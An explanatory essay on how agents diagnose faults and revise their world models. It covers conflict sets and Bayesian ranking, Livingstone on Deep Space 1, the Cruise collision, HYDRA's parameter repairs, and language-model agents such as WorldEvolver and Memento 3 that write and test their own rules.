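| Output of M1 | Minimal conflict sets | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Not measured | {M1, M2, A1} | {M1}, {M2}, {A1} |
| 4 | {M1} | {M1} |
| 5 | {M1} and {M2, A1} | {M1, M2}, {M1, A1} |
| 6 | {M2, A1} | {M2}, {A1} |

If M1 outputs 5, it must be faulty. But a working M2 and A1 would then have produced 5 + 6 = 11, so one of them must be faulty as well.

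Correct outputs can also help rule out explanations. The full circuit has a third multiplier, M3, and a second adder, A2, which adds the outputs of M2 and M3. A2 should output 12, and it does. If M2 were the only faulty component, it would have to output 4 to explain the 10 at the first adder, but then A2 would also output 10. So a fault in M2 alone cannot explain the observations, although faults in both M2 and either A2 or M3 can.

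Working with conflict sets is much faster than testing every combination of faults, but it can still be slow because, as Siddiqi and Huang note, the number of diagnoses can grow exponentially with the number of components. The details are also easy to get wrong. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson found that Reiter's published algorithm could miss some diagnoses, and they corrected it.

### Ranking the diagnoses

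Logic alone does not show which diagnosis is most likely. De Kleer and Williams's program, the General Diagnostic Engine, starts with a failure probability for each component and updates the probability of each diagnosis with Bayes' rule. In their example, each component has a 1% chance of being faulty, independently of the others. After outputs of 10 and 12, the probability that only M1 is faulty is 48%, and the same is true for A1. The program then recommends measuring the output of M1, because the result will help distinguish between these two diagnoses. The result is the expected 6, which raises the probability that only A1 is faulty to 94%.

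But A1 is working. For this example, de Kleer and Williams had chosen faults in M2 and A2 that cancel out at the second adder. The correct pair reaches 97% only after two more measurements, of M2 and M3. De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when one candidate approaches a threshold such as 90%, or a higher one if a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences. At 90%, the program would have stopped at A1. The 94% estimate was reasonable, because faults that cancel out are rare, but a repairer who acts on such estimates will sometimes replace a working part.

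A more basic problem for an acting agent is that the method requires an assumption about what can be at fault. De Kleer and Williams point out that troubleshooters assume the model is correct and attribute every discrepancy to the device, while scientists assume the opposite and change the model. A robot that fails to lift a box can't make either assumption. But the method works with any assumptions, including hypotheses about the world, so the robot could put "the gripper works", "the camera works" and "the box has the mass in the model" in a single conflict set and compare their probabilities.

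This only helps with assumptions that someone has listed. Because the method lets an abnormal component do almost anything, it can usually attribute the outcome to some component. If the circuit diagram is wrong and nobody has listed that as a possibility, the method will probably report a broken part.

### Livingstone on Deep Space 1

NASA tested model-based diagnosis in space in May 1999, when software called Remote Agent operated the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the software's three main parts: a planner, an executive that carries out the plans, and Livingstone, which diagnoses faults. Livingstone tracks every command from the executive and predicts what the sensors should show. If the readings differ, it searches for the most likely combination of component states that fits them, using a method based on de Kleer and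 Williams's work.

Livingstone's models are qualitative. For example, they record which way each thruster turns the spacecraft, but not by how much. This makes the models easier to write and check, and they are often still detailed enough for a diagnosis. The models also treat sensors as parts that can fail. Suppose the executive turns off a switch and the position sensor still shows it as on. If current is still flowing, the switch has probably failed, and the executive can repeat the command. If no current is flowing, it is more likely that the position sensor has failed. Most components also have an "unknown" failure state that fits any behaviour, so Livingstone can conclude that a part has failed in a way no engineer foresaw.

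After a diagnosis, Livingstone uses the same model to find a recovery action. If every recovery fails, the executive puts the spacecraft on standby and requests a new plan from the planner. For the most serious problems, the software waits for help from Earth, according to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*.

The engineers simulated four faults by feeding false readings to Remote Agent. In the first, a camera would not turn off, and after several attempts the software made a new plan that left it on. In the second, an electronics unit stopped communicating, and the software reset it. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reports that in the third test, the software correctly attributed the fault to a sensor instead of the device it was measuring.

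The fourth fault was a thruster valve stuck closed. Livingstone could infer from an error in the spacecraft's orientation that one of two valves was stuck, but not which one. It didn't need to identify the valve, because switching to another control mode would solve the problem in either case. This suggests a better stopping rule than a probability threshold: an agent can stop diagnosing when all the remaining explanations call for the same response.

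Two real problems also occurred, both in the software. On the second day, Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine because two processes in the executive were each waiting for the other, which had never happened in thousands of runs on the ground. A team member quoted by JPL credits Remote Agent with providing a list of possible reasons. Bernard and colleagues report that engineers used low-level commands to gather information before the team identified a missing piece of code as the cause.

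In the second run, a message with an important sensor value was lost before it reached Remote Agent, so the software's estimate of the engine's state no longer matched the true one. The mismatch turned out to be harmless. The team had known that lost messages could cause errors, but considered the remedy, resending the values at regular intervals, to be outside the scope of the experiment. The flight therefore showed that Livingstone could distinguish simulated faults that its designers had modelled, but provided much less evidence about faults they had left out.

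### Inferring unseen events

Livingstone looks for causes among the parts of a spacecraft. A robot in a street or a field also has to consider events outside itself, many of which it will not see. In *Learning Unknown Event Models*, Molineaux and Aha (2014) treat a surprise as a sign that the agent's account of the past is wrong. The agent looks for a different history that fits its observations. It can add events, remove events, or change its assumptions about facts it could not observe.

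Suppose a rover travels half as far as its model predicts. If the model contains a rule that mud slows the rover down, the agent can explain the surprise by assuming there was mud on its path. It then needs to correct only its belief about the ground, not its model. If the model has no rule about mud, no combination of known events will explain the shorter distance, and the agent concludes that an unknown kind of event has occurred. It can then use several such surprises to learn when the event happens. In Molineaux and Aha's simulations, an agent that learned this way made plans that were significantly more efficient to carry out than those of an agent that did not.

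An unseen event can explain almost any surprise, so an agent that can freely assume such events never has to conclude that its sensors or gripper are faulty. To avoid missing these faults, it has to compare how likely the different causes are.

### Calculating the cause of a failed lift

De Kleer and Williams assume that a component behaves in the same way every time, but a gripper can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Suppose a sound gripper fails in 10% of lifts and a weak one in 60%, and that 5% of grippers are weak. A single failure is six times as likely with a weak gripper, so each failure multiplies the odds of weakness by six. After three failures in a row, the odds are

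(0.05 / 0.95) × 6 × 6 × 6 ≈ 11.4,

or a probability of about 92%. After one failure, the probability is only 24%, and after two it is 65%. A successful lift reduces the odds, because a weak gripper succeeds only 40% of the time and a sound one 90%. If the fourth lift succeeds, the probability of weakness falls from 92% to 83%.

The 92% depends on there being no other explanation besides chance. Now suppose that the object may be heavier than the robot believes. Let this also have a prior probability of 5%, and let a sound gripper fail to lift the heavier object 60% of the time. For simplicity, assume that the gripper is not weak and the object heavy at the same time. The probability of each explanation after three failures is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of three failures:

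- Chance: 0.90 × 0.1³ = 0.0009
- Weak gripper: 0.05 × 0.6³ = 0.0108
- Heavy object: 0.05 × 0.6³ = 0.0108

Dividing each number by the total gives a probability of 4% for chance and 48% each for the weak gripper and the heavy object. The robot can be almost certain that the failures were not due to chance, but it can't tell which of the other two explanations is right. More lifts of the same object cannot help, because both explanations predict the same failure rate. This is a problem of identifiability, or whether the data can distinguish between the explanations.

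The robot can distinguish a weak gripper from a heavy object by lifting something of known weight that a working gripper can handle. A weak gripper will still fail 60% of the time, but if the first object was too heavy, the failure rate will drop to 10%. If this test lift fails, the probability of a weak gripper rises from 48% to 85%, and a second failure would raise it to 97%. If the first test lift succeeds, the probability of a heavy object rises to 65%.

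### Choosing the most informative test

The general rule is to choose the test with the highest expected information gain. The uncertainty about the cause is measured by the entropy H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the probabilities p of all the explanations. It is zero when one explanation is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The expected information gain of a test is

H(now) − Σ P(outcome) × H(after that outcome).

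The robot cannot know the outcome in advance, so it averages over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. De Kleer and Williams's program does the same when it chooses the measurement with the lowest expected entropy. In a chain of four components where only the final output is wrong, it measures the middle of the chain first. If the first component is more likely to be faulty than the others, the program measures closer to the start.

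In the gripper example, the entropy after three failures is 1.20 bits. The robot's options compare as follows:

| Test | Expected information gain |
|---|---|
| Lift the same object again | 0.03 bits |
| Lift a known object | 0.21 bits |
| Weigh the object on an accurate scale | 1.00 bit |

Trying again after a failed lift provides almost no information here. The expected gain is 0.03 bits, all of it from the small remaining possibility that the failure was due to chance. A scale is the best option because its reading is reliable, whereas both kinds of gripper sometimes fail and sometimes succeed.

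The rule doesn't account for the drawbacks of a test, such as the time it takes or the risk of dropping something. It also gives every distinction equal weight, even those that don't affect what the agent should do. On Deep Space 1, finding out which of the two valves was stuck would have provided information but wouldn't have changed the recovery.

A more serious limitation is that the calculation covers only the explanations on the agent's list. Suppose the object is slippery, which the robot has not considered. The robot runs the most informative test available, weighing the object, and the scale shows the expected weight. It therefore rules out a heavy object and raises the probability of a weak gripper to 92%, although the gripper is sound.

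### The Cruise collision of October 2023

A wrong diagnosis can also cause serious injury. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but also hit her. In January 2024, Cruise released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

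The investigation found that the taxi's software detected the collision but wrongly placed the pedestrian at the side of the car instead of in front of it, so it classified the collision as a side impact. After stopping briefly, the taxi tried to pull over to the edge of the road, as it was programmed to do. The pedestrian was underneath, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She suffered severe injuries. If the software had classified the collision as a frontal impact, the taxi would have stayed where it was.

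The taxi had some evidence that could have corrected the diagnosis. A camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software detected her legs briefly, but did not classify or track them.

The taxi detected at once that something had gone wrong, and pulling over is a reasonable response to many side impacts. But pulling over was safe only if the diagnosis was right, and it caused harm because the other explanation called for staying still. Staying still would have blocked a lane but been acceptable in either case.

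## Correcting parameters and rules

Once an agent has traced an unexpected outcome to an error in its model, it has to decide what the model should predict instead. If a single number is wrong, such as the success rate of a grip, the agent only has to decide how much to change it, but a wrong or missing rule requires choosing among many possible rules, often based on only a few failures.

### The weight of a prior

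Suppose a designer sets a robot's estimate of its grip success rate at 90%, but only four of its first ten lifts succeed. The data alone suggest a rate of 40%. However, ten lifts is a small sample, and the designer may have had good reasons for the 90% estimate.

Bayesian updating can combine the two by treating the designer's estimate as if it came from earlier trials. The estimate the robot starts with is the prior, and the number of imaginary trials behind it is the prior's weight. If the prior is a success rate m with weight w, and the robot then succeeds k times in n trials, the new estimate is

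(w × m + k) / (w + n).

If the earlier estimate of 90% has a weight of 20 trials, it counts as 18 successes and 2 failures. Adding 10 new trials with 4 successes gives a new estimate of (18 + 4) / (20 + 10), or 73%. With a weight of 2 trials, the new estimate is (1.8 + 4) / (2 + 10), or 48%.

| What the robot has experienced | Estimate with a weight of 2 | Estimate with a weight of 20 |
|---|---|---|
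| Nothing yet | 90% | 90% |
| 1 failure | 60% | 86% |
| 4 successes, 6 failures | 48% | 73% |
| 40 successes, 60 failures | 41% | 48% |

The weight should depend on how much the designer knows. An engineer who tested the gripper for a week and one who guessed may both write down 90%, but the first estimate deserves far more weight. If the weight is too low, the robot changes a good estimate too much after a few unlucky failures. A gripper that succeeds 90% of the time has a 10% chance of failing its first lift, and a robot with a weight of 2 would then lower its estimate to 60%. If the weight is too high, the robot corrects a wrong estimate slowly. If the true rate were 40%, the robot would need about 180 lifts to get within five percentage points of it with a weight of 20, and about 18 with a weight of 2.

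A constant that an engineer hard-codes into a model has, in effect, infinite weight, because no number of failures will change it. If engineers want their knowledge to guide an agent without overriding the evidence, they have to supply both an estimate and how many trials that estimate should count as.

The formula also averages the two sources when they flatly contradict each other. Under the prior with a weight of 20, the chance of four or fewer successes in ten lifts is about one in 380. A result that unlikely suggests that the designer was overconfident or that the gripper has changed, and in either case there is little reason to believe the 73%.

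### Forgetting factors

Bayesian updating in this form assumes that the success rate never changes. Suppose a robot has succeeded in 900 of 1,000 lifts when a worn motor lowers its true success rate to 40%. Because the old lifts still count in full, the estimate would take another 9,000 lifts to fall to 45%.

The usual remedy is a forgetting factor λ, a number slightly below 1. Before adding each new outcome, the agent multiplies its counts of successes and failures by λ, so older outcomes gradually count for less. With λ = 0.95, a lift counts about half as much after 14 more lifts, and the robot's estimate rests on the equivalent of about 1/(1 − λ) = 20 trials. If the robot has used this factor from the start, its estimate will fall to 45% after about 45 lifts on average.

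A short memory makes the estimate noisier. While the gripper still works properly, the robot's estimate will vary around 90% with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, compared with about one point for an estimate from 1,000 lifts. A short memory also reduces the influence of the designer's prior. After 45 lifts, a prior that started with the weight of 20 trials has the weight of only two.

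An agent could instead keep a long memory while its predictions stay accurate and reduce the weight of the old counts only after an alarm. It would then depend on its monitor to detect the change.

### Learning preconditions and effects

An agent can't add a rule by updating a parameter, but it can learn an action's preconditions and effects from records of past attempts. A fact that was false during a successful attempt can't be a precondition, so each success can shorten the list of candidates. A failure means that at least one precondition was missing. If only one candidate was false at the time, it must be a precondition. If two were false, the agent can't tell which of them mattered, just as a conflict set with two components does not identify the faulty one. This reasoning assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state.

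*Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) considers an agent that must not fail, such as a team of tiny robots delivering drugs inside a patient's body. The agent is not allowed to experiment, so it learns from recordings of successful runs, such as those of a human operator, which contain the full state before and after every action. To be safe, it treats every fact that was true each time an action was taken as a precondition of that action, and it counts only the changes that appear in the recordings as effects. It never takes an action missing from the recordings.

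In the paper's example, a truck moves a package between locations A, B and C. In the first recording, the truck drives from A to B, picks up the package, drives to C and unloads it. The package was at B during the first drive, so the learned model allows that drive only when the package is at B. A second recording removes this unnecessary condition.

Stern and Juba prove that the learned model is safe, meaning that every action it permits will work and will have exactly the predicted result. Permitted actions work because the model's list of assumed preconditions must include all the true ones. The predictions are correct even if an effect never shows up in the recordings. For example, driving might lock the truck's doors, but if the doors were already locked before every recorded drive, the recordings would show no change. The model would then treat locked doors as a precondition and permit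 a drive only when the doors are already locked, so its prediction that they will be locked afterwards is correct.

The disadvantage is that the agent may find no plan even when one exists. Stern and Juba calculate how many recordings are enough for the agent to solve at least a fraction 1 − ε of solvable problems, with probability at least 1 − δ:

(2 ln d) × (A/ε) × (X + log₂(2A/δ)),

where A is the number of actions, X is the number of state variables and d is the largest number of values a variable can take. The truck has 12 actions and two variables with at most four values. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 3,600 recordings. This is a worst-case figure, and an agent could need far fewer. The more useful result is that the number grows in proportion to the number of variables, and only slightly faster than in proportion to the number of actions.

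The calculation assumes that new problems come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, and the proof of safety assumes that the world's rules stay fixed. The second assumption is a serious limitation for an agent whose model has just failed. If the gripper has worn out, past successes no longer prove that a lift will work, so a model built on them isn't safe.

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) shows how to represent all the models that fit a set of demonstrations. From these, an agent can derive a cautious model, whose plans are safe to carry out, or an optimistic one, for speculating about whether a plan exists. The optimistic model can also use failed demonstrations. An agent correcting its own model probably needs some of this optimism, because it can't discover that a precondition is unnecessary until the agent or someone else tries the action without that precondition.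 Other research relaxes the requirement to see the full state. NeSyAM, the method in *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), learns probabilistic effects from partial observations, mainly by requiring its account of events to be consistent over time.

### How HYDRA repairs a planning model

An agent can start with a model that people wrote, rather than learn one from nothing, and search for a small change that makes it fit its observations again. HYDRA, the planning agent that Chao and colleagues adapted to air missions, works this way. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes the original version. HYDRA's models use PDDL+, a planning language that can express continuous change and events outside the agent's control. In a model of the game Angry Birds, for example,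 a bird's flight is a continuous process and its collision with a block is an event.

After each episode, HYDRA simulates its plan in the model and compares the predicted states with the observed ones. The inconsistency of the model is

C = (1/N) Σ γⁱ × (distance between observed and predicted state i),

where N is the number of observed states. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later states less weight, because small errors accumulate during an episode. If C exceeds a threshold that the designer has chosen, HYDRA looks for a repair.

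The designer supplies a list of numbers that HYDRA may change and a step size for each, such as 1 for the mass of a cart. HYDRA first tries changing each number by one step up or down. For each change, it simulates the same plan in the altered model and recalculates C. It then adds further steps to the most promising candidate, and continues until C falls below the threshold. It ranks candidates by both C and the number of steps, which favors short repairs. A faster version changes only one number per repair.

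The main test was CartPole++, in which an agent must keep a pole upright on a cart for 200 time steps by pushing the cart in one of four directions. After seven episodes, the experimenters made the cart ten times heavier without telling the agent. They compared HYDRA with the same planner without repairs and with two deep Q-networks, neural networks that learn by trial and error how valuable each action is. Only one of the networks kept learning after the change. Performance fell to about 40% of the maximum for the planners and 20% for the networks. HYDRA recovered to nearly 100% in as few as six episodes, while the network that kept learning had reached only about 40% after 300. One of HYDRA's repairs added 9 to the cart's original mass of 1, giving the correct value of 10. The search took 19 seconds, or 1.3 seconds on average in a faster version.

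This comparison favours HYDRA because its designers had written the cart's physics into the model and made the mass an adjustable parameter, while the network had to relearn its behaviour from rewards alone. The result is good evidence that a mostly correct structure makes adaptation faster. But it shows little about how well HYDRA's search works, because no baseline estimated the constants of the same equations by a standard statistical method.

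Other changes to CartPole++ gave mixed results. When gravity doubled to 20 m/s², the planner still performed well and HYDRA made no repair. At 80 m/s², no push could keep the pole up, and HYDRA kept trying to repair the model without success. When the agent's pushes became twice as strong, HYDRA estimated their force at 20 or 21 newtons, against a true value of 20. When the pushes became four times as strong, its first repair was sometimes wrong because a single episode did not contain enough information, but it found the right value after later episodes.

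Mohan and colleagues also tested HYDRA in two games. In ScienceBirds, a version of Angry Birds, gravity increased after seven episodes and the birds fell short of their targets. HYDRA recovered its earlier performance by episode 28, although the time it needed varied a lot between the five trials. In PogoStick, a crafting task based on Minecraft, trees started yielding two to five times as many logs. HYDRA corrected the yield in its model after one episode, and its average score rose from about 10,000 to 15,000. It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the correction, because the extra logs might also have helped an agent with an uncorrected model. The tests in both games lacked such an agent for comparison.

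### What HYDRA cannot repair

HYDRA can change only the numbers on its list, so it cannot add a precondition, an effect or a new process. In ScienceBirds, the list contains gravity, the speed of the birds and the toughness of the pigs. The game can introduce a storm that pushes the birds, but the list has no number for wind. At best, HYDRA could partly compensate by changing gravity or speed, and its predictions would then be wrong whenever the storm stopped. Some grey-box designs handle such cases by adding a learned correction to the known equations.

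Agents sometimes succeed without a correct model. In one ScienceBirds level, hitting the lower pig collapses a platform, and the debris blocks every shot at the upper pig. HYDRA has no operator that could add this effect to its model. But it can also adapt more crudely, by moving a task that keeps failing to the end of its list. It began to shoot at the upper pig first and won about half the time, while a version without this option lost every game.

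The experiments also assume that the world changes only once, between episodes. Mohan and colleagues do not guarantee that a repair is correct, and they list changes to the model's structure as future work. The later version for air missions has the same kind of operators but less information. Several aircraft act at once, so the earlier states do not line up with the predicted ones, and Chao and colleagues therefore compare only final states. Many different errors can lead to the same final state.

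### Revisions that fit by accident

Any method of revision can overfit, meaning it adjusts the model to chance events. Suppose a robot has succeeded in seven lifts and failed in three, purely by chance, and looks for a missing precondition, a fact that was true in all the successes and false in all the failures. An irrelevant fact that is true half the time has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting this pattern. But if the robot tracks 1,000 such facts, and they are independent, there is a 62% chance that at least one will fit. The robot might then conclude that lifting works only when a certain lamp is on.

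One successful lift with the lamp off would disprove the rule. If the robot kept lifting regardless of the lamp, it would have a 99% chance of achieving one within ten more lifts. But a robot that believes the rule will not lift with the lamp off, so it never collects that evidence. Rules that wrongly forbid an action can therefore last much longer than rules that wrongly permit one, which fail as soon as the agent relies on them.

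Preferring small changes helps protect against overfitting. A short repair has fewer ways to match noise, and single faults are usually more common than double ones. HYDRA also stops as soon as the inconsistency falls below the threshold, instead of searching for the closest fit. However, what counts as small depends on the designer's choices. In CartPole++, adding 1 to the cart's mass takes one step, while adding 1 to the pole's length takes ten, so HYDRA would tend to change the mass even if both repairs fitted equally well.

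A small repair can also fit the observations without matching what changed in the world. In *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models*, Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues (2023) tested the same repair method on the simpler, two-direction CartPole. In one test they changed the pole's length and gravity, and in the other the pole's length and the cart's mass. The paper gives two example repairs, one changing only the length and the other only gravity, so neither matches the changes made in either test. The agent still returned to its best performance in about 20 episodes. Such a repair may be good enough for balancing the pole but still give wrong predictions about other things, such as how fast a dropped object would fall.

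### Keeping several repairs

If several repairs fit, the agent doesn't have to choose one immediately. Hwang and Won (2026) simulated 24 two-stage devices in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*. Each stage accepts some settings of four switches and rejects others. The agent starts with six observations and a wrong rule for each stage. In one recorded task, 20 rules for the first stage and nine for the second fitted everything the agent had seen.

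A language model had also proposed one repair for each stage. In this task, an agent that relied entirely on the proposed repair predicted that every cheap option would fail, and used a backup that cost 8. A second agent gave the proposed repair half the weight and divided the rest equally among all the rules that fitted. It ran a test that cost 1 and found that a cheaper option would work, for a total cost of 4.25. A third agent gave every fitting rule equal weight and ran no test, and its total cost was 3.25.

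Hwang and Won chose this task as an illustration. Over all 1,536 tasks, and without any tests, the second approach cost 2.14% less than relying on the proposed repair. This gain is small, and most of it came from a minority of the devices. When the agents did repeated work and learned from its results, equal weights cost less than giving half the weight to the proposal. The extra weight acted like too strong a prior. A proposed repair should get more weight than its rivals only if earlier proposals from the same source have usually been right.

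### Testing a revision on old cases

A revision can also correct one prediction but make others wrong. If the PR2 responded to the dumbbell by increasing the mass of every object in its model, it would correctly predict the failed lift but stop lifting wooden blocks that it can easily carry. Software fixes can likewise break something that used to work, so programmers run regression tests, which repeat old checks after every change.

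An agent can test a revised model by replaying stored experience through it. If the new model mispredicts cases that the old one predicted correctly, the agent should reject the revision or restrict it to the objects or situations where the old model failed. HYDRA's published repair algorithm scores each candidate repair against a single trajectory, which helps explain why its first repairs were wrong in the test with stronger pushes.

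For planning models, the old cases can be whole plans. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) studies repairs written by language models. It defines a repair as a set of small edits and judges it against positive plans, which should work, and negative plans, which should not. Both kinds are necessary because a repair judged only against positive plans could pass by deleting preconditions until every action is always allowed.

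Replay can also block a correct revision if the world has changed. After someone disabled the PR2's shoulder joint, every earlier movement of that joint would have counted as evidence against the right repair. The agent therefore has to estimate when the change happened, and test the revision on recent cases and on older ones that the change should not affect. An agent that discards too many old cases loses its protection against bad revisions, but it may reject a good revision if it keeps too many.

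## Language-model agents that revise their own world models

HYDRA can correct numbers in its model, such as the strength of gravity, but it cannot add a missing mechanism like a storm. An agent built on a large language model can do both, because the language model can write a repair that no designer listed in advance, for example a rule that wind pushes birds to the left.

Such an agent can store its world model in its weights, in text that it keeps, or in a program that it writes. The weights are billions of numbers set during training, and they let a language model predict, without any notes, that opening a fridge will reveal food. The text can hold earlier outcomes or general rules, which the agent's software adds to the prompt before each prediction. A program calculates the next state directly, as a physics simulator does.

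People can read rules written in text or code, and can delete or rewrite them one at a time. This is hard to do with a model's weights, because a rule about fridges, for example, has no labelled location and is stored in the same numbers as unrelated knowledge. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, add that retraining a large model after every mistake would be expensive and could make it lose other knowledge.

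### How WorldEvolver turns mistakes into rules

Zhang and colleagues built WorldEvolver, a system that revises only text and leaves the language model's weights fixed. They tested it in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, text-based simulators of a household and a school science laboratory. The same language model chooses actions as the agent and, under a different prompt, predicts the simulator's replies as the world model.

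Suppose an apple is in the fridge and the agent drafts the action "examine apple 1". The software searches its memory for the five past actions with the most similar wording. It measures similarity as the number of words two actions share, divided by the number of distinct words across the two. The world model uses these five actions and their outcomes, its list of rules and the current observation to predict the next observation. In this example, it wrongly predicts that the agent will take the apple out of the fridge.

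The software shows the agent only predictions whose confidence score reaches a threshold. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the language model gave to each piece of text in the prediction. After reading a prediction, the agent chooses its action again. If it chooses a different action, the world model makes a new prediction for that action, so that the software later compares the outcome with a prediction for the action the agent took.

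After the action, the software stores what happened. The language model then converts both the prediction and the observation into short facts, such as (apple 1, in, fridge 1), so that a difference in wording doesn't count as a discrepancy. If the facts differ, the language model writes a general rule that would have prevented the mistake, such as "Examining an object does not move it."

Each rule starts with a score of 1. The score rises when later observations support the rule and falls when they contradict it, and the world model receives only rules with a positive score. Each change is 1 divided by the number of rules, so a bad rule becomes harder to remove as the list grows. With 20 rules, a bad new rule disappears only after contradictions outnumber confirmations by 20, and with 100 rules the margin must reach 100.

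The prompt for writing rules is also limited to things that should have stayed the same. If the world model fails to predict a change, for example that opening the fridge reveals an apple, no rule covers it, and only the stored outcome records the error.

### Better predictions, but few extra tasks solved

WorldEvolver improves predictions a lot. The figures below show how often predictions made with Gemma-4-26B, an open model from Google, matched the simulator's reply word for word.

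| What the world model can use | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Weights and rules | 7.5% | 2.7% |
| Weights and past outcomes | 47.2% | 34.7% |
| Weights, rules and past outcomes | 52.9% | 51.6% |

Past outcomes account for most of the improvement. Some of it probably comes from style, since five real replies also show the language model how the simulator phrases things. On a looser measure based on word overlap, the ALFWorld score rose from 35% to 77%, so the model's predictions from its weights alone were better than the 3.6% score suggests.

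The effect on tasks is much smaller. Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of agent, ReAct, which writes down a thought before each action, and ReflAct, which writes down how its situation relates to the goal. Each agent had five attempts per task. Converted from percentages into tasks, the results without and with WorldEvolver were:

| Language model and agent | ALFWorld, of 134 tasks | ScienceWorld, of 90 tasks |
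|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, ReAct | 32 → 35 | 40 → 47 |
| Gemma-4-26B, ReflAct | 35 → 37 | 38 → 45 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct | 66 → 68 | 59 → 57 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReflAct | 67 → 63 | 54 → 57 |

The weaker model, Gemma, improved in all four comparisons, while GPT-5.4-mini improved in two and got worse in two. The confidence intervals overlap in every case, so these numbers are weak evidence that WorldEvolver helps agents finish tasks.

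Another experiment shows that prediction accuracy and task success are only loosely connected. Erasing the agent's memory before each sequence of actions reduced word-for-word prediction accuracy in ScienceWorld from 52% to 21%, but erasing it before each task lowered the success rate by only about one percentage point. The second test was milder, because the agent kept its memory across the five attempts at a task. But Zhang and colleagues also point out that a wrong prediction matters only if it leads to a harmful action that the agent cannot undo after seeing the result.

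### When predictions make actions worse

An agent can do worse with wrong predictions than with none. In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues gave a Gemma agent no prediction, a noisy one or a perfect one, and compared its next action with a teacher's. The agent chose the teacher's action more often with perfect predictions than with no prediction, and less often with noisy ones.

The task results are consistent with the prediction results. One rival method predicts up to five steps ahead, but its one-step predictions were mostly less accurate than those made from the model's weights alone. GPT-5.4-mini's ReflAct agent solved 41 ALFWorld tasks with this method and 67 without a world model.

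WorldEvolver withholds predictions with low confidence, but its confidence score is an unreliable measure of prediction quality. In ScienceWorld, confidence averaged 98%, while word overlap with the environment's actual reply averaged 61%. The designers therefore use the score only to rank predictions, and some thresholds are 99.999% or higher. The ranking is also weak. When two predictions differed in quality, the better one had the higher confidence 70% of the time in ScienceWorld and 66% in ALFWorld, compared with 50% for guessing.

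In one failure, the agent tried to take a soap bottle out of a bin. The retrieved memories included a successful attempt to take one from a shelf, so the world model predicted success, but the simulator returned "Nothing happens." This is a small example of the qualification problem, since memories of successful actions do not list everything that has to be true for the actions to work.

Agents also have trouble using correct predictions, so better predictions would not solve the whole problem. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine vision-language models try an action in a simulator before taking it. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake, pushing boxes and controlling a robot arm. For these tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate.

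Most models still did worse on average with the simulator than without it, and the exceptions were all in the GPT-5 family. Across these tasks and a set of questions about images, some models used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused about 15% of the predictions they received. Larger GPT models used the simulator less often than smaller ones, while Llama models used it most often and gained little. Requiring agents to simulate first didn't reliably help. Qian and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is deciding when to simulate, what to simulate and how to act on the result.

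Perfect predictions helped the Gemma agent, which seems to conflict with this result, but that agent received the right prediction without asking for it and was tested only on its next action. Qian and colleagues' agents had to choose what to simulate and then complete a whole task. Stronger models are now available and may use simulators better.

### From code rules to whole programs

An agent can make its rules more binding by turning them into code. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *WALL-E 2.0* for an agent whose language model predicts only whether each action will succeed or fail. They argue that an action's effects can usually be worked out from that prediction. For example, if crafting a table succeeds, the agent will have one more table and less wood. A full prediction would also have to include the weather and passing animals, which are partly random.

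The language model reads the record of its exploration and proposes rules, for example that an item can't be made unless a table is nearby. It translates each rule into a short Python function. When the agent considers an action, the functions check it and return a verdict, a reason and a suggestion, and the agent revises its plan until the plan passes.

WALL-E 2.0 also removes unnecessary rules. It first selects the rule that corrects the most wrong predictions in the record, then the one that corrects the most of those remaining, and so on. The algorithm does not penalize a rule for making correct predictions wrong, so it could keep a rule that forbids too much.

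Zhou and colleagues report a 98% success rate in ALFWorld after four rounds of learning. In Mars, a Minecraft-like game that changes some familiar rules, the agent's success rate was 16.1% to 51.6% higher than those of earlier methods. The ALFWorld figure isn't comparable with WorldEvolver's because the agents used different language models.

In WALL-E 2.0, a language model makes the basic prediction and the code corrects it. *Memento 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program as the whole world model. Its agent runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and plays the games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players must discover the rules and the goal without instructions. The agent keeps a rulebook in English and a Python program that implements it. A planner uses the program to search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and the agent follows that sequence until a prediction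 fails.

Suppose a rule in the rulebook is that a certain move produces the mirror image of a badge, but the badge turns clockwise instead. The agent first decides whether the rule is wrong or the program implements it incorrectly. If the rule is wrong, the agent rewrites it and then updates the code. The new program must pass two checks before the planner can use it. It must reproduce all 4,096 screen cells in every recorded observation, and the language model must judge that it matches the rulebook.

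Exact replay is a strict regression test, but it cannot distinguish between rules that fit the same evidence. If every wall so far has been in column 7, "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" both pass. The agent prefers the simpler explanation, which often helps but does not guarantee that the explanation is correct.

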